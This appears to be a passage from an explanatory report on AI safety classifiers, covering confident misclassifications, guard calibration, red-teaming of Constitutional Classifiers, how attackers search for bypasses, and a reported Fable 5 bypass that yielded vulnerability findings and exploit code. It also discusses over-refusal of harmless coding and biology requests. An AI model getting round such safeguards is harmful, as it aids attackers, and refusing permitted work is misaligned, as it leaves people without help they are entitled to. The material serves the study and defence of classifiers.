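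The scores in the table are the lowest of 10,000, so they show that confident misses exist but not how common such misses are. Some of the low scores may also have a reasonable explanation. In one of the two examples that Kezins and colleagues print, an unrelated reply about news articles follows a list of sexist remarks. A low score would make some sense if the classifier gave most weight to the reply.

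The study's main purpose was to test whether a classifier can come with a mathematical guarantee. The last step of each classifier, like the linear probe described earlier, computes the log-odds of harm as a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. Kezins and colleagues drew a box around the internal numbers of known harmful inputs and calculated the lowest log-odds score anywhere in the box. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier catches every input whose internal numbers fall in the box.

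Suppose a classifier has two internal numbers, x and y, and computes the log-odds as 2x − y. If x ranges from 1 to 4 and y from 0 to 3 for harmful inputs, these ranges form a box. The lowest log-odds in the box are 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, which gives a score of 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 isn't guaranteed to catch every point in the box. None of the three real classifiers got such a guarantee. However, the lowest-scoring corner of a box may not correspond to any real text. In this example, there may be no harmful input with both x = 1 and y = 3. Low scores on actual inputs are therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the lack of a guarantee.

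### How often mistakes are confident

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, measured how many mistakes models make with high confidence. They asked seven general-purpose models to classify combinations of an image and a text query as safe or unsafe, using two test sets and 15 wordings of the instruction. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chose. With the threshold at 0.5, a mistake with confidence above 0.9 has a score more than 0.4 from the threshold.

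For each model and test set, Weng and colleagues examined the wording that ranked eighth of the 15 by the quality of its probabilities. These are the results for five of the models on one test set, UnsafeBench:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Share of mistakes with confidence above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.9% | 99.1% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.5% | 93.9% | 72.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73.0% | 90.6% | 52.6% |
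| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 66.7% | 85.6% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 49.7% | 71.6% | 7.9% |

In nine of the 14 combinations of model and test set, more than half of the mistakes were this confident. Gemma made confident mistakes on about 24% of all items (25.1% × 94.5%), compared with 4% for Llama. Llama was still the worse classifier, because it was wrong about half the time.

A confident score can also change with the wording. Weng and colleagues sorted the items by how much their scores varied across the 15 wordings. The models were wrong on 44% to 53% of the tenth that varied most, depending on the model and test set. Many of these mistakes would count as near the boundary under the third test in the opening section, which is whether the decision changes, even if a single wording gives a score of 0.95.

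But the models were still wrong 13% to 40% of the time on the tenth of items that varied least. In several combinations, the answers to these items almost never differed across the 15 wordings, so the mistakes were confident and stable. Neither a score band nor repeated trials would have identified them.

These were general models following an instruction, and classifiers trained for moderation could do better. The percentages also don't apply to production traffic, because about 40% of the test items were unsafe.

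### The calibration of guard models

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of decisions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

Guard models, which developers train to moderate content, tend to be better calibrated than general models. On test sets that didn't overlap with the guards' training data, Hu found an average calibration error of 0.13 for four guards and 0.205 for six general models. An error of 0.13 is still a large gap between confidence and accuracy. Hu also cites a 2025 audit of nine guards on twelve benchmarks that found overconfidence.

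*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) counted the mistakes that a range of guards made with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but it made substantially more of these confident mistakes than the team's own guard, LLaDA-Guard. Its calibration error was also higher, at 0.138 compared with 0.088. The team has an interest in LLaDA-Guard doing well, but the result for Qwen3Guard fits the other evidence of overconfidence.

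Lek and colleagues also examined how guards arrive at such scores by revealing each prompt from left to right in steps of 10% and recording the score after each step. The scores of most existing guards often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious phrase appeared, even in a harmless prompt. In one example, moving the words "credit card details" within the sentence could reverse the decision. A guard that reacts to fragments in this way will give few requests a middling score, whether or not its decisions are right.

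There is evidence on the other side. If confidence told a developer nothing about mistakes, half of them would fall in the less confident half of the decisions. In Hu's tests the less confident half contained well over half:

| Model | Error rate, all items | Error rate, more confident half | Share of mistakes in the less confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
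| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

Mistakes tend to lie closer to the threshold than correct decisions, but between 16% and 38% of the mistakes were in the more confident half. Temperature scaling can't change these shares, because it preserves the order of the items.

The 0.9 cut-off, by contrast, depends on how confidence is scaled. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most overconfident of Hu's models, temperature scaling with T = 9 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.62. Some of the confident mistakes in the image tests would probably also move towards the threshold after temperature scaling.

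### Why good calibration would not be enough

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can make most of its mistakes far from the threshold. In this invented example, the classifier acts at 0.5 and each score is exactly the fraction of such requests that are harmful:

| Score | Requests | Harmful requests among them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 990,000 | 495 | Passes |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 400 | Passes |
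| 0.40 | 500 | 200 | Passes |
| 0.90 | 1,500 | 1,350 | Blocked |

The classifier misses 1,095 harmful requests, and only 200 of them (18%) score within 0.1 of the threshold. The risk per request is much higher in that range, where 200 of the 500 requests (40%) are harmful, so a developer with only a few hours for review should review those 500. But this would not catch the other 895 misses, most of which the classifier had rated as almost certainly harmless.

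A classifier's confident mistakes fall outside a narrow score band by definition, so the share of traffic in the band doesn't include them. The theorems about failures at the harm limit don't describe them either, because those theorems concern harm rather than classifier scores. A developer who found that only 0.01% of traffic was in the band would know that few decisions were close, but couldn't infer a limit on how many clearly harmful requests the classifier had passed.

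### Red-teaming four generations of classifiers

The largest published record of deliberate attacks on a deployed type of classifier comes from Cunningham and colleagues. They red-teamed the four generations of Constitutional Classifiers whose refusal rates are compared in an earlier section. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A failure counted as serious if a single strategy worked on at least six of the eight questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high on a checklist as an unprotected model's answer.

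| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | 95% confidence interval | Hours to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 27 on average, for the four that worked on all eight questions |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 | 100, for the one that worked on all eight |
| Earlier two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 | 33 on average |
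| Production-grade system with probe | 1 | About 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 30 |

The estimated rate fell or stayed level with each generation, but there were few failures and the intervals overlap heavily. If the newest system were as vulnerable as the oldest, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the campaigns over time, raising the maximum reward from $25,000 to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and giving testers sample questions with the marking criteria. These changes probably made the later campaigns harder tests of the classifiers, so the true improvement could be larger than the table suggests.

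The hours should also be read with caution, because testers reported their own and only those who succeeded are counted. On the newest system, the one success took 30 hours, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. The total is a better guide to how long it takes to find a failure, though a very rough one because there was only one success.

The count leaves out some successes. No strategy from the reward programme worked against the earlier two-stage system on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme later found strategies that did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes let attacks through. These failures don't depend on a request's score, because even a perfect classifier can't block a request if the software ignores its decision.

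Cunningham and colleagues don't give the scores of the successful attempts, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how many were close to the threshold. The attempts were probably not borderline in the sense that informed people would disagree about them, because the testers wanted detailed help with weapons questions, which the policy clearly forbids.

The team also compared the linear probe with two separate classifiers of different sizes on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. The two classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's, and combining the probe with the larger classifier caught more attacks than either did alone. A second classifier would have helped little if the missed requests had been impossible to judge from their text, so at least some of the misses reflect the weaknesses of a particular classifier.

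### Sampling by users and searching by attackers

It is tempting to treat one failure in 198,000 attempts as negligible. For a user who stumbles into requests by habit, it would be. An attacker, however, can keep trying until something works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/198,000, and at the testers' average pace of about 114 attempts an hour, the results are:

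| Attempts | Chance of at least one serious failure | Time at the testers' pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | Half a minute |
| 100 | 0.05% | 53 minutes |
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 88 hours |
| 198,000 | 63% | 1,736 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 99.4% | About 8,800 hours |

These chances are the same whether one person makes a million attempts or a thousand people make a thousand each. In the second case, each person has only a 0.5% chance of success, but at least one of them will almost certainly succeed and can tell the others.

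The figures are uncertain because p is estimated from one event. Across the confidence interval for p, the chance of success in 10,000 attempts ranges from about 0.1% to 25%. Real attempts also aren't independent. Skilled attackers learn from each refusal, so their later attempts are more likely to work, while others repeat one failed idea hundreds of times.

The formula is least accurate after the first success. A serious failure is a strategy that works on at least three quarters of the test questions, so an attacker who reuses it on similar questions no longer faces odds of 1 in 198,000. The attacker could succeed more than half the time until the developer blocks the strategy.

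The same argument applies to any estimate based on ordinary traffic. Let F be the set of requests that get past the safeguards and lead to serious harm. Ordinary users send a request in F with probability P(F), and an attacker does so with probability Q(F). A small P(F) would keep Q(F) small if the attacker could send no request more than c times as often as ordinary users do, because then

Q(F) ≤ c·P(F)

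Nothing enforces such a limit. Someone who knows a single request in F can send it every time, which makes Q(F) equal to 1 even if ordinary users would type that request less than once in a billion messages. A random sample of traffic can therefore show how often ordinary users encounter failures, but not how hard it would be for a determined person to find one.

The rate of 1 in 198,000 shouldn't be applied to ordinary traffic for the same reason. Its denominator is the number of attempts by testers. Cunningham and colleagues counted only testers whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using the free access for something else.

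### What a search costs the attacker

The reply to this argument is that searching takes a lot of time and money. At the testers' pace, a million attempts would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Automated tools can shorten that, but the attempts still cost money, and the developer may change the classifier in the meantime.

An attack that gets through may produce worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of graduate-level science under two different attacks. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. That is a handicap for someone who needs correct technical details. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the difference between the two results suggests attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

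Failed attempts can also make an attacker easier to detect. If the classifiers refuse 5% of an attacker's requests, 10,000 attempts produce 500 refusals. An account with the ordinary flag rate of 0.05% would produce five for the same number of requests. A company that counts flags by account could notice the difference long before the attacker had a good chance of success.

This works less well for people who have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. In the earlier invented example, users who asked about chemistry, biology or nuclear science also had a flag rate of about 5%, so staff would have to read the conversations to tell a chemist from an attacker. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts. If the developer has released the classifier for download, an attacker can do much of the search on a private computer, where the developer can't see it.

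Anthropic distinguishes minor bypasses from harmful ones by what the attacker obtains. A minor bypass reaches only requests in the safety margin, or sometimes requests of ambiguous purpose. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic considered all the reported bypasses of Fable 5 minor and knew of no universal one. A wide safety margin makes it more likely that a bypass will be minor.

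These obstacles considerably lower the risk from casual attackers. They do less to stop a well-funded group that needs to succeed only once, and such groups are the main reason for having classifiers against weapons and serious cyberattacks.

### The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026

A failure close to the boundary can still have serious consequences. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using them, but it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

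The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Using this method, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, writes that the government was concerned about AI safety and security but quotes no official, so the government's detailed reasoning is known mainly from Anthropic's account.

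The government's caution is easy to defend. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model underneath, so only the safeguards keep those abilities from the public. A bypass three days after release was a reason to doubt them, even if its first results were modest, and there was no agreed way to judge its severity quickly.

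Anthropic describes the bypass as a "borderline case" that involved only routine defensive work. In its tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. The company reports that government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

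The test results are good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have unlocked with more effort. The label "borderline" is also slightly too lenient. In Anthropic's description of its classifiers, requests to find vulnerabilities are ambiguous, a step beyond the probably harmless requests in the safety margin, and requests to build a chain of exploits are clearly harmful. Demonstrating a single exploit falls between the two.

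Much of the disruption fell on ordinary users, though hardly any of them would have come across the failure. They lost the model for nearly three weeks. When it came back, the new classifier that blocked the reported method also flagged more harmless coding requests, so the boundary now affected their daily work.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The proposed scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The criteria don't include the classifier's score or how often similar requests appear in ordinary traffic.

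## Combining the evidence into an estimate and a decision

None of the published rates measures how many requests are borderline. A rough estimate is still possible for a hypothetical service if each input is labeled with its source.

### One day of requests

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and uses one two-stage classifier to screen for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If its rates match those Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting each exchange as one request, the first stage escalates 5.5 million requests a day (5.5%) and the system flags 50,000 (0.05%).

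The missing input is the share of genuinely borderline requests in each group. The percentages below are guesses:

| Group | Requests a day | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Escalated, then passed | 5,450,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Never escalated | 94,500,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Borderline requests a day | | 8,000 | 65,000 | 307,000 |
| Share of all requests | | 0.008% | 0.065% | 0.31% |

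The high estimate is 38 times the low one. Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows where the uncertainty comes from:

| Input | Status | Range tried | Borderline requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | Assumed; a real operator would have measured it | Fixed | No effect on the share |
| Flag rate | Borrowed; measured on Sonnet 4.5 | 0.025% to 0.1% | 61,000 to 75,000 |
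| Escalation rate | Borrowed; measured on Sonnet 4.5 | 2.75% to 11% | 38,000 to 120,000 |
| Borderline share of flagged requests | Assumed | 5% to 50% | 58,000 to 80,000 |
| Borderline share of requests escalated, then passed | Assumed | 0.1% to 5% | 16,000 to 283,000 |
| Borderline share of requests never escalated | Assumed | 0.0001% to 0.01% | 65,000 to 74,000 |

The most important number is the share of borderline cases among requests that the system escalates and then passes, and nobody has published it. The closest comparison is the disagreement rate of just under 4% among ToxicChat's annotators, but that rate covers toxicity in general and includes annotators' mistakes. The escalation rate probably matters less than the table suggests. Lowering the first threshold adds mostly easy requests, so the borderline share would fall as the escalation rate rose.

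A real operator could narrow the range with a small expert review. If several experts read a random 1,000 of the requests that the system escalated and then passed, and found 10 borderline ones, the 95% confidence interval for the borderline share of those requests would be about 0.5% to 1.8%. The estimate for the whole service would then narrow to between 0.04% and 0.11%.

Requests that the first stage never escalates are harder to check. If one in 1,000 of them were borderline, ten times the high assumption, that would add 94,500 borderline requests a day, more than all the others in the middle estimate. The estimate also leaves out subjects that this classifier doesn't screen for, such as cyberattacks and self-harm.

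### Why the average misleads

Suppose the service has 10 million users, each sending 10 requests a day. If 1% of them work in a sensitive field, half of their requests are borderline, and nobody else sends any, the service-wide share is

1% × 50% = 0.5%

Each of those 100,000 people sends about five borderline requests a day, and the chance that a given one of them sends none that day is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the same 500,000 requests came evenly from all users, about 4.9% of users would send at least one on a given day, and few would send more than one.

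Even when borderline requests make up a much smaller share of traffic on average, it matters how concentrated they are among users. If the 65,000 borderline requests in the middle estimate all came from the same 100,000 people, they would make up 6.5% of those people's requests, and about half of the group would send at least one on any given day.

The average also depends on how many requests specialists send. If they sent 50 a day instead of 10, and half were still borderline, the borderline share of all requests would rise from 0.5% to 2.4%, even though no type of request had become harder to judge.

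Companies haven't published such rates by profession, but complaints and the companies' own programmes suggest that traffic near the boundary is concentrated in some professions. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash at Fable 5's launch, when it emerged that the service would reroute questions in areas such as biological and chemical research. In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists. Anthropic's free credits had until then mostly supported the biological sciences, so the company was trying to attract some of the people whose questions were most likely to fall near the boundary.

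### When a boundary impossibility result matters

An impossibility result about the boundary matters to a particular system only if three conditions hold:

- The defence belongs to the class that the theorem covers.
- An output at the threshold would do harm.
- Requests arrive there by habit, or someone can steer them there.

Here is how the Defense Trilemma, the theorem about wrapper defences, applies to three kinds of system:

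| System | Covered by the theorem? | Harm at the threshold? | Do requests get there? | Does the theorem matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-rewriting filter for an AI agent | Only if it is continuous and leaves safe prompts alone | Depends on the harm limit | Yes, if attackers can write some of the input | It can |
| Blocking classifier | No | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Model trained to give partial answers | No | Usually less | Yes | No |

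Of the three, the rewriting filter is the only one where the theorem could be a practical concern. Suppose a filter rewrites each web page before it reaches an agent that can send email. The unavoidable failure is harmless if the harm limit is set so that the agent at worst sends a slightly odd summary to its own user, but it is harmful if an output at the limit could include sending a private file to a stranger.

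Ordinary web pages may seldom come near the limit, but attackers write pages too. Bhatt and colleagues note that an attacker can use binary search to steer towards the steep part of the boundary, where unsafe prompts can stay unsafe. In a simple binary search, the attacker starts with one text that works and one that fails, tries a text in between, and repeats the search in the half where the result changes. Ten tries shrink the gap about a thousandfold if the attacker can see whether each one worked.

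Agents add another complication because they pass text through several tools. Bhatt and colleagues show that if each tool can at most double the distance between two inputs, five tools can multiply it by up to 32. If the other constants equal 1, a prompt at distance 0.01 from the fixed boundary prompt could lead to harm up to 0.32 above or below the limit, compared with 0.01 without the tools. They call this a wider failure band, but the inequality allows lower harm as well as higher, so it shows that long chains of tools make harm less predictable, not greater. The inequality also assumes that the whole chain leaves safe prompts unchanged, which most tools don't do.

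As one remedy, they suggest restricting what a prompt can contain, for example by requiring a standard format. Checking every combination of two features with 25 settings each takes 625 tests, but with ten features it takes about 95 trillion. They concede that a defence that learns from examples may not need to check them all.

A blocking classifier fails the first condition because its decision switches between allowing and blocking at the threshold, but its confident mistakes are still a concern, as are attackers who search for them.

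The theorem doesn't cover safety training either, because training changes the model's behaviour instead of rewriting its prompts. If a developer put a rewriting filter in front of a model trained to give partial answers, the theorem could apply to the filter. But the failure it guarantees matters much less if the model's answers near the limit are mild.

### A second classifier

The way to handle uncertain requests with the least compute is to recheck them with a better classifier. Anthropic's system for Sonnet 4.5 does this using a small fraction of the compute the previous generation needed. In the invented service, the second classifier would run on 5.5 million requests a day instead of 100 million.

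A second classifier corrects the first one's errors, but it can't settle cases where informed people disagree. In the middle estimate, it passes 54,500 borderline requests a day and flags 10,000, and some reviewers would have disagreed with each of those decisions.

Human review is far more expensive. If each request takes two minutes to read, reviewing all 5.5 million escalated requests would take about 23,000 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing only the 50,000 flagged ones would take about 210 people. A large company could staff that, but users would wait hours for an answer, so human review is better suited to checking accounts later than to deciding single requests.

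### Fallback

With fallback, a weaker model answers a doubtful request, so the system doesn't have to settle whether the request is harmful. How much the user loses depends on how much weaker that model is.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and in *Claude Mythos 5.2* Anthropic attributes differences between their scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, so by that account the safeguards lowered Fable's score by 0.7 percentage points.

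On sensitive subjects, it is useful to compare the top model with a possible fallback. Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's less capable Opus line, scored 82.6% on protein design with its safeguards off, compared with 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%.

Because these gaps are small, an honest user loses little when a request falls back to the weaker model, but fallback also provides less protection. If the weaker model is nearly as capable, an attacker loses little too, so most of the protection has to come from that model's own safeguards. A developer that relies on fallback therefore has to repeat the comparison whenever the weaker model improves.

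### Partial answers

A model can also give the harmless part of an answer and leave out the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this.

A weakness of models trained to choose between answering and refusing is that their choice can depend on the user's apparent intent, even when the information requested is the same. One user asked for the electrical details needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, phrasing the question like an engineering exercise, and OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full. When the same question began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused.

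The new method judges the answer instead of the intent. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then practises on safety-related prompts and receives a reward of

r = h × s

where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. (This h is not the probability of harm used earlier.) The helpfulness score also credits indirect help, such as a safer alternative. With invented scores, the three kinds of reply to a dual-use request might compare as follows:

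| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

OpenAI changed its written policy to match. The old policy on wrongdoing told the model to refuse any prompt that too closely resembled a request for instructions. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For instance, the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but it should refuse a user who states an intention to cause harm, even if the information is general.

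Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers per prompt from each model. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. A reasoning model graded the answers.

In the controlled comparison, the new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, but other differences between the models may explain part of these gaps.

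Helpfulness rose in every group. The largest gain in the controlled comparison, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts. A bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2, so replacing refusals with advice would be enough to produce most of that gain.

The remaining unsafe answers were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled comparison on these prompts, the new training left safety unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

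People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, with three to five reviewers for each comparison:

| | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The human results matter because the automatic grader might favor the same behavior that OpenAI trained into the model. The human reviewers agreed with the grader on the direction of the effect, although the difference in safety was small. None of the experiments shows how common dual-use requests are, because OpenAI selected prompts on sensitive topics.

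Partial answers take little computing time, but they leave out details that professionals need. GPT-5 declined to give the pyrotechnics user any numbers and offered a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template to fill in, so a licensed technician would have to find the values elsewhere. Partial answers also still require a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable levels of detail, and people can disagree about that boundary too.

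An invented set of losses shows when a partial answer is the best choice. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. A full answer to a harmful request costs 10 units, and a refusal of a harmless one costs 1. A partial answer leaks a tenth of the harm and costs an honest user 0.4. The expected losses are:

| Probability p | Full answer: 10p | Partial answer: p + 0.4(1 − p) | Refusal: 1 − p | Best choice |
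|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.98 | Full answer |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.52 | 0.80 | Partial answer |
| 60% | 6.00 | 0.76 | 0.40 | Refusal |

The partial answer is best when p is between about 4% and 38%. If the only options were a full answer and a refusal, the best choice would change from one to the other at p = 1/11, or about 9%, so partial answers replace some full answers and some refusals.

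The range shrinks when the possible harm is catastrophic. If a full answer to a harmful request does a million units of harm and a partial answer does a tenth as much, refusal is better once p exceeds about six in a million. Partial answers about weapons are therefore defensible only if they do far less than a tenth of the harm, which is a reason to keep using classifiers to screen requests on these subjects before they reach the model.

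### Verified access

Some requests are borderline only because the provider doesn't know who is asking. Verified-access programmes supply that information. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic announced the plan for biology access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, as a programme developed with the US government, and researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2.

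A parallel programme for security work separates requests by whether an honest user could plausibly need them. Anthropic blocks ransomware development and mass data theft by default, and applicants can't unlock them through the programme. It also blocks exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive security tools by default, but defenders can apply to have those blocks adjusted. Applicants must identify themselves and their organisation, describe their work and attest to their security controls. Independent researchers can apply only for the programme's "Defense" level of access.

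OpenAI has a similar programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, and a more selective one for biology. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the biology programme is for select institutions with OpenAI service agreements, and the company considers their governance and safety before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

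Verification takes users' time and somewhat reduces their privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. The company is developing an alternative that runs the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems, and some security customers can keep an existing exemption until that alternative is ready.

Neither company has published how many blocked requests its programmes release, but an invented example shows how they could change the odds. Suppose 950 of 1,000 requests for exploit code come from defenders and 50 from attackers. The programme verifies the senders of 600 of the defenders' requests and, by mistake, one of the attackers':

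| Group | Defenders' requests | Attackers' requests | Share from attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Verified | 600 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Not verified | 350 | 49 | 12.3% |

The service can now answer most verified requests with little risk. But the remaining requests are more suspicious on average, so the developer has a reason to treat them more strictly. The unverified defenders who send 350 of these requests could then be worse off than before. They are likely to be students, small laboratories and independent researchers, who have the most trouble qualifying for verification.

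The best choice for the invented service depends on how many people send the 10,000 borderline requests it flags each day. If the requests come from a few hundred laboratories, verifying those laboratories would resolve most of them. If 10,000 different people each send one, few would apply for verification to ask a single question, so partial answers or fallback would help them more.
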